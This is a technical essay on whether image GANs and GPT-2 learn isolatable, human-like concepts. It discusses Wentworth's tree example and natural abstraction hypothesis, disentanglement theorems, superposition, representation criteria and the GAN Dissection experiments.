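# Whether GANs and GPT-2 learn separable, human-like concepts, and how the claim is tested

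## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains on photographs and then produces new pictures of the same kind. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, trains on web pages and then continues whatever text a user supplies. Neither learns from examples labeled with the concepts they contain, but researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, have reported parts of both that seem to represent concepts. A "concept" here means a category or property that people use and can usually name, such as tree, door or female. The reports leave open whether each concept can be picked out as a separate component and whether it is the same concept a human has.

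The researcher John Wentworth made the claim well known in his field, AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) first imagines a physical simulation of some humans, accurate down to the molecules, and asks in what sense such a model "knows" human values. He then applies the same argument to trees, using a simulated forest. The simulation would predict anything anyone could observe about the trees, but it has no variable for "tree". To find a tree in it, a person would need an additional, very complicated rule that sorts molecules into trees and everything else. Wentworth calls that rule the embedding of trees in the model and concludes that predictive power alone does not supply it.

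In real networks, though, the embedding of a concept seems simple, consisting of one neuron, one channel, or one direction among a few neurons. Wentworth's example comes from *GAN Dissection* by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), who found units in an image generator that matched trees and removed trees from its pictures by switching such units off. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about a tree matters to things far away from it, so using it helps any predictor of limited capacity. He used trees as a stand-in for human values. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values too, but only about a 10% chance that the whole route from there to an aligned system would work.

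In the comments, Donald Hobson doubted the example. He wrote that the network recognises trees "or at least green things", and noted that the grass looks rather brown in the picture with few trees, which is roughly what one would expect if the unit responded to greenness. He worried more that many quantities rise and fall together in training data. Human values might correlate with dopamine levels, the curvature of smiling lips and presses of a reward button, and it would be terrible to optimise hard for a component that tracks all of these together.

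Wentworth replied that the pictures came from a GAN, which trains against an adversary, and that the adversary would exploit a notion of "tree" as crude as "green things". Hobson agreed that the network must contain the concept somewhere, or the pictures would not be good. But he said it could be there in a complicated and indirect form, and he doubted whether the single unit the researchers had selected represented it. Wentworth granted that this was plausible and that the embedding might not be simple.

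Wentworth's concession is bigger than its casual tone suggests. The forest simulation already has a complicated embedding of trees, so only simplicity distinguished the trained network from the simulation. But he conceded only a possibility, and neither man had data to settle it.

### How a GAN makes a picture

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, *G*, takes a latent vector *z*, which is a random list of numbers (512 of them in many designs), and turns it into an image through a series of layers, from a coarse grid up to full resolution. The discriminator, *D*, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2014, wrote the objective of training as

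min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

where *x* is a photograph from the training set and E means the average over many samples. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator's weights so that photographs score higher and generated images lower. The next adjusts the generator's weights so that its images score higher. The generator never receives a photograph as input. It improves only by way of the discriminator, through which the training program works out how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score.

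If a generator put green blobs where trees belong, the discriminator would soon score those images low, and the resulting adjustments would push the generator towards trunks, branches and sensible places for a tree to stand. Wentworth is right about that part. But the discriminator receives only the finished picture, and the formula has no term for the generator's individual units. One unit might produce the trees, fifty units might each do part of the work, or the trees might depend on a complicated function of an entire layer. If the pictures are the same, the score is the same, so the discriminator pushes the generator to produce realistic trees but doesn't determine where in the generator they are represented.

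GANs are also a slightly odd example for an argument about "predictive power" because a generator doesn't predict anything in the ordinary sense, so GPT-2 fits the wording better.

### How GPT-2 continues a text

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position in a text, it outputs every token's probability of coming next. Training adjusts its weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To write text, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

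Inside the network, every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a learned code for the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers then reads from the stream and adds to it. Each layer does this in two stages:

- Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds in a mixture of what their streams contain, in those proportions.
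- A block of neurons then works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds a multiple of its own output vector back to the stream.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream into scores for all 50,257 tokens. OpenAI released the model in four sizes, all of them tiny by the standards of 2026:

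| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers in the stream | Heads per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | 307,200 |

### Units, directions and subspaces

An activation is the number that part of a network outputs for a given input. A unit is one neuron or, in the convolutional layers of an image network, one channel. A channel applies the same computation at every location, so it produces a grid of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of units treated as a single quantity.

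The distinction matters a lot for the tree example, and two units are enough to show it. The activations below are invented. The last two columns are directions, given by half the sum of the two units and half their difference.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree in summer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare tree in winter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
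| Grey road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the sum is 1 for both trees and 0 otherwise, so it tracks "tree". Half the difference tracks "green". Neither unit alone tracks either concept, but a researcher who collected the pictures that activate unit 1 most strongly would find summer trees and might well label it "tree". Switching the unit off would seem to confirm the label, because the summer tree goes from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the same as the grey road. But the summer tree then loses its "green" score as well as its "tree" score. The lawn also goes from (1, −1) to (0, −1), which lowers its "green" score from 1 to one half.

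Working along the direction avoids this. Subtracting (1, 1), the amount of "tree" in the summer picture, from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), the lawn, which is still fully green and has no tree.

A subspace is the set of all activations one can reach by combining one or more directions. The multiples of (1, 1) form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace, and the two directions in the table together span the plane. A line can represent a concept that varies in degree. The months of the year may need two dimensions, because placing December next to both November and January requires a circle. Here, "component" means any unit, set of units, direction or subspace proposed as the carrier of a concept.

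### Three claims about one tree

Someone who writes that a network "has" the concept of a tree may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that a concept, such as "tree", is decodable, meaning that some computation on the activations, however complicated, can determine whether a tree is present. A stronger claim is that the concept is isolatable, meaning that a simple component represents it and can be changed without changing other concepts. A further claim is that this component is human-like, meaning that it covers the same cases as the human concept, including odd ones, and relates to other concepts in the same way. A human-like tree component would cover oaks, and forests would consist of the things it picks out.

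Trees are decodable in the forest simulation but not isolatable there. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a biological example in *Use and usability*, a review of how several sciences talk about representation. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the objects in view, but it needs much more processing before a simple readout could extract that identity. An example with two units shows the same distinction. If a picture contains a tree when exactly one unit is on, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are trees, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not. A line of code can decode this without error, but a weighted sum with a cutoff cannot. If the sum is below the cutoff when both units are off, and turning on either unit alone raises it above the cutoff, then turning on both also raises it above the cutoff.

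A concept can also be isolatable without being human-like. For example, a direction might track large leafy things rooted in the ground. An engineer could turn it up or down without changing the buildings or the sky. But it would include hedges and exclude bare winter trees, so it would not match the human concept "tree", and a test set of summer photographs without hedges would not reveal the difference. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes the same problem in a method that derives a direction from example pictures. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples, the direction may stand for "orange" rather than "basketball".

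In the thread under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth allowed that logs, saplings and petrified trees are borderline cases, but held that the category of trees is still precise. He compared it to a cluster of data points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread, whose centre and width have exact values even though many individual points are hard to assign. A commenter answered that this depends on the shape of the clusters. With enough data from a mixture of Gaussians, one can recover each of them, but an L-shaped region splits into two rectangles in two equally good ways. The commenter predicted that if one took two networks trained on different data, ideally of different designs, found the tree unit in each, and showed both networks something like a plastic Christmas tree, the units would often give considerably different measures of how much of a tree it is. This disagreement is much more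 useful than the one about green things because an experiment could test the prediction.

Monitoring a model by reading its activations requires a decodable concept, and steering it precisely by changing them requires an isolatable one. Both monitoring and steering can fail in unfamiliar situations if the component resembles the human concept only in familiar ones. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions of such methods, for instance that a concept is one linear direction, sits in one layer and stays the same across contexts. It warns that the methods work less well, or fail, where these assumptions are false.

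### When a component counts as a representation

Philosophers have a further set of demands, and they bear on how much a correlation between a unit and trees can prove.

Under Freiesleben's two conditions, a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear (coactivation), and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). His standard for a *human* concept is lenient: at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard "tree or green thing" very nearly qualifies, since Hobson used it and Wentworth understood him. Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, a study of abstraction in image networks, draws a distinction that this lenient standard would erase. He argues that a system can have its own category representations without having concepts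 in the stricter sense, which requires agreement between people and objective standards for applying the concept correctly. "Human-like", as defined above, falls between category representations and strict concepts. It requires agreement with people on cases and relations, but leaves open whether a network could take part in a shared standard.

Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for representation in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* and turns each into a test for language models.

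The first is information: the activations must bear information about the property. Harding tests this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property *Z* from the activations *h*. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once one has the activations. The probe's expected loss can never fall below that remaining uncertainty. A probe with a low loss therefore guarantees a minimum of information, and this is decodability under another name.

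The model must also use the information. Harding's example concerns BERT, a language model from Google that fills in blanks. In a sentence where the man with the children does something "at us", BERT correctly rates "waves" above "wave". Suppose a researcher erases the information about singular and plural from the activations, and the preference disappears. This could mean that BERT was using grammatical number, or that the erasure damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activations may also carry. Harding therefore requires that, after the intervention, probes for every other property predict nearly what they predicted before. She admits that this is demanding in practice. Because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, she also requires that the erasure defeat every successful probe that could plausibly resemble those layers, though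 she leaves open which probes those are.

The control resembles the requirement that a concept be isolatable, except that Harding allows any function of the activations as an intervention, whereas an isolatable concept needs a simple component. Unlike a probe, the test for use also detects when a system holds relevant information in an easily decodable format but never uses it, a possibility that Baker and colleagues stress.

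The last criterion is that the activation can be wrong. Harding counts an activation as misrepresenting a property if changing it to better match the true value, with everything else held fixed, would improve the model's output. For example, if BERT wrote "wave" after a singular subject, and changing the activation's encoding of the subject from plural to singular made BERT write "waves", then the activation had misrepresented the subject's number.

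Other philosophers have doubts about this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes it harder to generalize about what a model represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for studying beliefs. Freiesleben does not use it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it and considers how it might apply to a network that a simple causal model describes almost perfectly.

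Dropping it seems to make human-likeness harder to test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Some state in an animal's brain occurs whenever the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and be right both times. The correlations are the same in either case. Hobson's objection has the same form: a unit that responds to trees and to hedges could be a faulty detector of trees or a flawless detector of trees-or-hedges. Baker and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to faces and, they suppose for the sake of argument, equally to electrical outlets. The response to an outlet counts as an error only if we assume what the area's activity is useful for, such as recognising other people. Without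 some such assumption, we can't tell whether a system is misapplying a human concept or correctly applying a different one.

GPT-2 can meet all three of Harding's criteria in principle, because its activations respond to a text that already exists and that they can get wrong. GANs fit the criteria less well, because a unit in the generator causes the tree in the picture instead of responding to it. The unit can still carry information about the tree, since the two are correlated whichever way the causation runs, and use is easy to test by switching the unit off and looking at the picture. Error is harder to define, because there is no tree outside the picture for the unit to be wrong about. The nearest equivalent would be a unit that is strongly active where the finished image shows something else. Freiesleben is sceptical that single units represent human concepts, but he still expects more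 from generative models than from classifiers, because generating a scene takes a richer set of concepts than classifying one. He also gives Bau and colleagues credit for studying what units do when someone manipulates them.

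## What theory predicts about separable concepts

Wentworth's position requires trained networks to contain simple embeddings of human concepts, so a proof that training on unlabeled data produces them would settle much of his argument with Hobson. The best-known theorem on the question suggests the opposite. It concerns disentanglement, the goal of a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled data cannot determine which quantities a model should keep separate without assumptions about both the model and the data.

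### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose that a collection of pictures varies in only two ways, the size of an object (*z*₁) and its colour (*z*₂), and that each independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of the pair is

*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

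*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2  and  *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

Since *u*₁² + *u*₂² = *z*₁² + *z*₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent. If one generator turns size and colour into a picture, a second can undo the rotation and then apply the first. When their inputs are drawn from the same bell curves, both generators produce the same pictures equally often. But in the second generator, raising *u*₁ by √2 raises size and colour by 1 each, and neither coordinate changes size without also changing colour.

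Many GANs use latent vectors made of independent Gaussian numbers, so one could rotate the latent vector, adjust the first layer's weights to compensate, and get the same pictures and discriminator scores. GPT-2's residual stream can be rotated almost as freely, because the layers read from it and add to it through weight matrices that could also be adjusted to compensate, although a normalisation step before each block treats the coordinates slightly unequally. In contrast, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each neuron or channel separately, so rotating them would usually change what the network computes. If any single units match concepts, they are therefore more likely to be neurons or channels than coordinates of the latent vector or residual stream.

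The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that have a density, Gaussian or not. Any such set of factors has infinitely many one-to-one maps that preserve the distribution and make every new variable depend on every old one. The pictures alone don't determine which set of variables produced them, so a representation learned only from the pictures must mix the factors of at least one set.

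A rotation does little to stop a concept from being isolated. Size no longer has its own coordinate, but it still has a direction, (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2. Other maps can remove that direction too. For example, one map turns every point around the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. Each thin ring of points rotates in place, so the distribution stays the same, but the line along which only size varies becomes a spiral, and no single direction tracks size any more.

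This proves that the data don't determine whether a network's concepts are separate or mixed up, so the outcome depends on the network's design and training. It doesn't prove that the concepts in a real GAN are mixed up. Researchers call a design's built-in preference for some solutions over others its inductive bias, and Locatello and colleagues accept that a suitable bias might produce separable concepts in practice.

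### Twelve thousand models

They then looked for such a bias in six existing methods, all versions of the variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuilds the picture from them. Each version adds a penalty meant to make the numbers more independent or to limit how much information they carry. They trained each method with six penalty strengths on seven sets of simple pictures, using 50 random seeds for every combination, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Because they knew the true factors behind every picture, they could score the models with six published measures of disentanglement. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports over 150,000 scores.

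Method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and a bad seed.

The team also could not find the lucky runs without labels. Quantities that can be computed without the true factors, such as the error in the rebuilt picture, showed no clear relation to the scores. Settings that did well on one set of pictures helped little on others. When only the seed changed, a setting chosen for its earlier score matched or beat a random choice in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on different pictures, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

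If the data forced a concept to have its own component, the random seed should hardly matter, so these results count against the strongest version of Wentworth's claim. It is less clear how widely they apply, because the study included no GANs or language models and used images much simpler than photographs. Several of the measures also reward a model for giving each factor its own coordinate, so a model that stored size cleanly along a diagonal direction could still score badly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against matching units than against matching directions.

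### Assumptions that restore the factors

A hidden variable is identifiable if the data determine it, up to harmless changes such as renumbering or rescaling. For example, if the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian signals, the signals are identifiable. This approach generally fails for non-linear mixtures, and later work has looked for other assumptions that would make the signals identifiable.

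Varied data can help. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, consider a base set of pictures and several filtered sets, such as one with only dark red objects. The filtering may be noisy. They assume that a smooth function produces each picture from hidden variables, that different values of those variables always give different pictures, and that every simple concept is a direction in the hidden space. Under some further assumptions that they call mild, if there are *n* concepts and *n* + 2 of these sets, or "environments", any two models that fit all the sets must agree on the value of each concept in each picture, apart from shifts, rescaling and the order of the concepts. Earlier results typically required as many environments as there were hidden dimensions.

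The learner has to receive the sets separately, though, and somebody has to filter the data to make them, which comes close to labeling. A GaN that trains on a single pile of bedroom photographs has only one such set. GPT-2 trains on web pages from many kinds of sources, but its training mixes them without recording which source each page came from. Rajendran and colleagues also assume, based on earlier experiments, that concepts are directions, so their theorem can't explain why they are.

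In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) rely on sparsity instead. They start from causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In their account of pictures, parts give rise to wholes, as wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement make a bicycle. The central condition is that each part must be the only one shared by some group of wholes. Wheels would meet this condition if they were the only part that bicycles and skateboards shared. If knights always appeared with horses, a learner would end up with a single concept that combines the two.

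The result also requires that a picture contain full information about its concepts, that the probabilities vary smoothly, and that the parts respond in sufficiently different ways to changes in the whole. Under these assumptions, any other model that produces the same pictures, and whose concepts have no more parts than the true ones, must recover every concept separately. The proof works from the top down, beginning with text captions. Changes in the caption pick out groups of visual concepts, and the overlaps between groups identify individual concepts. Changes in those concepts are then used in the same way to identify the concepts one level below.

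The GANs that Bau and colleagues dissected were trained on photographs without captions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the GAN objective doesn't favour sparse structure. Kong and colleagues tested their ideas on two newer generators that use captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. They imposed sparsity after training with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. With too little sparsity, the resulting graph of concepts was dense and hard to interpret, and with too much, it no longer accounted for the picture of a cat's face that they were analysing. Someone therefore has to choose the level of sparsity at which the concepts make sense. This is a reasonable way to find useful components, but it is weak evidence that the generator itself satisfies the theorem.

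### Concepts from next-token prediction

GPT-2 fits a different result much better. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts *c*, each with a finite number of values, give rise to both the text so far (*x*) and the next token (*y*):

*p*(*x*, *y*) = Σ*c* *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. The language model computes its own probabilities by multiplying its final activations, *f*(*x*), by a vector for each token, as GPT-2 does. If training has succeeded completely, the two sets of probabilities are equal. Comparing them for enough different tokens gives

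*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*c* = *c*ᵢ | *x*)]ᵢ + *b*

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values, and the matrix *A* and the vector *b* are the same for all texts. The final activations are therefore approximately a linear function of how probable each combination is, given the text so far.

The approximation depends on several assumptions, and GPT-2 meets some of them better than others:

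| Assumption | Does GPT-2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The token vectors differ in enough ways to span the space of activations | Very likely, with 50,257 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions |
| The predicted probabilities equal the true ones | No. The larger versions predict better than the smaller ones, so at least the smaller ones fall short |
| The text so far and the next token together almost determine every concept | Doubtful for a writer's tone or intent |
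| Replacing one token by another, with no other context, hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts | Plausible for "the" and "a", less so for "Paris" and "goalkeeper" |
| The text so far affects the next token only through the concepts | Only if "concepts" include spelling, grammar and exact names |

A technical condition also limits how much two tokens can make the probabilities differ in context. The first and fourth assumptions are in some tension because the same group of tokens must satisfy both. Liu and colleagues give intent and tone as examples of concepts that a sentence may not reveal. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a similar model but assumes the text so far determines only some "core concepts" and leaves the rest open, which seems closer to ordinary writing.

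Even if every assumption held, the formula would not give each concept its own component. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, but GPT-2 Small's stream has only 768 numbers. Different sets of probabilities can therefore produce the same activations, unless the probabilities have a simpler structure, such as independence between the concepts. *A* is also unknown in advance, so the stream's coordinates may mix the concepts, just as *u*₁ and *u*₂ mix size and colour.

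Liu and colleagues call the hidden variables human-interpretable, but their proof doesn't depend on that property and also applies to variables that no person has a word for. They report results consistent with the theorem on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of language models, but they did not test GPT-2.

### More directions than units

Liu and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent human concepts as directions in their activations. They list three kinds of evidence for it:

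- The difference between the activations for "men" and "women" is approximately the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so a direction seems to stand for gender.
- Adding a suitable vector to a model's activations can change one property of its output, for example from false answers to truthful ones.
- A probe that takes only a weighted sum of the activations can often predict a concept, such as whether the output will be in French.

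A successful probe shows only that a concept can be decoded in a simple way. Adding a vector could show that the concept can be isolated, but only if the experimenter also checks that nothing else changed. Both results are compatible with a direction that spreads over hundreds of units.

Another difficulty is that a stream of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and people have far more concepts than that. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one way around this limit in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Superposition means storing more features than there are units, in directions that overlap. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a smaller number of hidden units and then rebuild the list. With five features and two units, the outcome depended on how often the features were active.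 When they were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In an example with invented numbers, two units represent trees, doors and sheep as three directions 120 degrees apart. A readout measures how far an activation points along each direction.

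| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Tree readout | Door readout | Sheep readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Door | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sheep | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Tree and door | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative readouts with zero, it recovers any single object perfectly. With two objects present, both are recovered at half strength, and with three, every readout is zero. How well this works depends on how rare the objects are. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, only about 0.7% of pictures contain two or more, and the squared error, summed over the three readouts, averages about 0.004. Giving each unit to one object and ignoring the third would produce an error of 0.05. If each object appears in half of the pictures, sharing units produces the larger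 error, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

Under superposition, single units should often fail to match concepts, because when there are more features than units, at least one unit must help represent several features. Unit 1 looks like a tree unit, since only trees make it positive. But if a researcher switches it off for a picture of a door, the activation becomes (0, 0.87) and the door readout drops from 1 to 0.75.

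Looking for directions only partly solves the problem. Unit 1 in the example lies exactly along the tree direction, so removing that direction from every activation would weaken the doors in the same way. Subtracting only the tree's contribution from a picture that contains a tree avoids this damage, but it requires knowing that the tree is there and how strongly it is active. How well a concept can be isolated is therefore a matter of degree, even when every concept has a definite direction.

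Experiments on toy networks show that training can produce superposition. The experimenters defined the networks' features in advance and kept them independent in most of the experiments. Tests on GPT-2 itself are needed to determine whether it relies on superposition, and for which concepts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The results so far don't explain why a network's features should be the ones people use. Wentworth's answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which extends his explanation of the tree units to concepts in general. It has three parts. First, the world abstracts well, meaning that most things have small summaries of the kind he took "tree" to be. Second, people's concepts are mostly such summaries. Third, a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same concepts, as Wentworth writes in a short outline.

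*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), examines the idea in the most detail. It illustrates the first part with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon hides the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, while the cat's position and direction continue to matter. Many animals with quite different goals would need to track those same two things, which is the intuitive reason to expect convergence.

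They also point out that convergence on the same information isn't enough. One learner might track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, while another might track only a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives a continuous range of possible concepts. The hypothesis therefore needs the further claim that learners choose from a roughly discrete set that includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them. This is the 45-degree problem again, and no theorem of Wentworth's addressed it at the time of their review.

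### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved a cleaner result about when two sets of concepts must be translatable. Alice and Bob have statistical models of the same world that give the same probabilities for two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with completely different hidden variables, or latents. Each person's latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the latent's value. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that its value can be worked out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone.

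The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to this. Either of two well-separated regions is enough to estimate it very precisely, and once it is known, the positions of molecules in one region give practically no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, because it mediates between them. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's latent, they have its value in common, so Bob's latent determines it too. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since either one trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee covers both cases only if *X*₁ alone and *X*₂ alone each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

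The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

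Applied to a trained network, the theorem shows only that a concept is decodable, in the sense used here. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two halves of a GAN's picture. The latent vector determines the whole picture, so it trivially mediates between the halves. If the GAN also produces pictures with the right probabilities, any natural latent of the halves is a function of the latent vector. For GPT-2, the streams at all positions of a text together mediate between that text and its continuation. Whether the text is in French is nearly redundant information, because either part usually reveals it, so it must be approximately a function of the streams. But it is also approximately a function of the raw list of tokens, and the function may be as complicated as the rule that finds trees in Wentworth's forest simulation.

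It doesn't separate concepts from each other either. Any one-to-one recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent, so if size and colour together form one, *u*₁ and *u*₂ together do too. "Tree" would probably not be a natural latent on its own. The two halves of a photograph of a tree also share the season, the light and the species, so each half would still carry information about the other even if we knew that the picture showed a tree. Jenner and colleagues had already complained that Wentworth's mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into individual concepts.

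Their main objection was that information theory doesn't account for how a system encodes information. Their example was a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who wants to read it. Wentworth agreed and said this was the main problem he was working on. The objection still applies to the 2025 theorem, which measures everything in bits.

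Critics also objected that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles are always either both to the left or both to the right of some point, each particle's position reveals the side. Describing the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the redundancy. Wentworth answered that physical causes act locally, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, and that mixing the states of distant regions makes no sense. His critics were unconvinced, since describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is reasonable physics. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division into *X*₁ and *X*₂. This assumption seems fairly mild for photographs and text, because both come in pieces that people and networks share.

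The third part of the hypothesis is the least supported. Jenner and colleagues found no theorem showing that training leads different learners to the same abstractions, and *Natural Latents* offers only an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two observables, which fits Wentworth's point about predictors of limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that each observable determines by itself, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs. These properties are a decent reason to expect some convergence, but they don't establish how often training finds such a variable, or whether it puts the variable in a component that anyone could isolate. Wentworth has described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

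## Single units in image generators

Channels are the most likely place in a GAN to find single units that match concepts. Bau and colleagues looked there in 2018, in the study behind Wentworth's tree example. They assumed that a layer's activations contain information about which objects are in the picture. The later layers compute the picture from those activations alone, so a program could work out from them whether the picture contains a tree. Every visible object is therefore decodable at every layer. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether a layer's units divide into a set that the object mainly depends on and a remainder that hardly affects it, which is close to asking whether the object is isolatable.

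The experiments mainly used Progressive GANs, whose training starts with tiny pictures and adds layers for finer detail. Each network had trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens, and generated pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Much of the work focused on layer 4, which has 512 units that each produce an 8 by 8 grid of activations.

### Matching units to objects

To label a unit, the researchers enlarged its grid to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate network, the segmenter, then assigned the pixels of the same picture to classes such as "tree" or "sofa". It had learned the classes from photographs in which people had outlined and named things, and it covered 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

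IoU = E|*M* ∩ *S*| / E|*M* ∪ *S*|

where *M* is the set of marked pixels, *S* is the set of pixels that the segmenter assigns to the concept, the bars count pixels, and E means the average over many pictures. An IoU of 1 means that the two regions always coincide, and 0 means that they never overlap. Each unit takes the label of the concept with which it scores highest.

Here are two invented cases, with the picture reduced to 64 squares:

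| | Fairly good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with tree | 10 | 8 |
| Squares marked for the unit | 12 | 8 |
| Squares with both | 6 | 1 |
| Squares with either | 16 | 15 |
| IoU | 6/16 = 0.38 | 1/15 = 0.07 |
| Squares where unit and segmenter agree | 54 of 64 (84%) | 50 of 64 (78%) |

One unit in a GAN trained on dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a GAN trained on living rooms matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. If the regions marked by the table unit had the same total area as the tables, an IoU of 0.34 would mean that the two overlapped over about half of that area. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues could see nothing obvious that the marked regions had in common except that they were tables.

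A score of 0.34 is better than it looks, because the segmenter is itself imprecise. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the sequel to the first study, that the segmenter's mean IoU on objects is 23.4%. Even a unit that matched people's outlines perfectly would therefore score badly against the segmenter on many classes. But the average covers hundreds of classes, and the segmenter probably does better on common ones such as tables.

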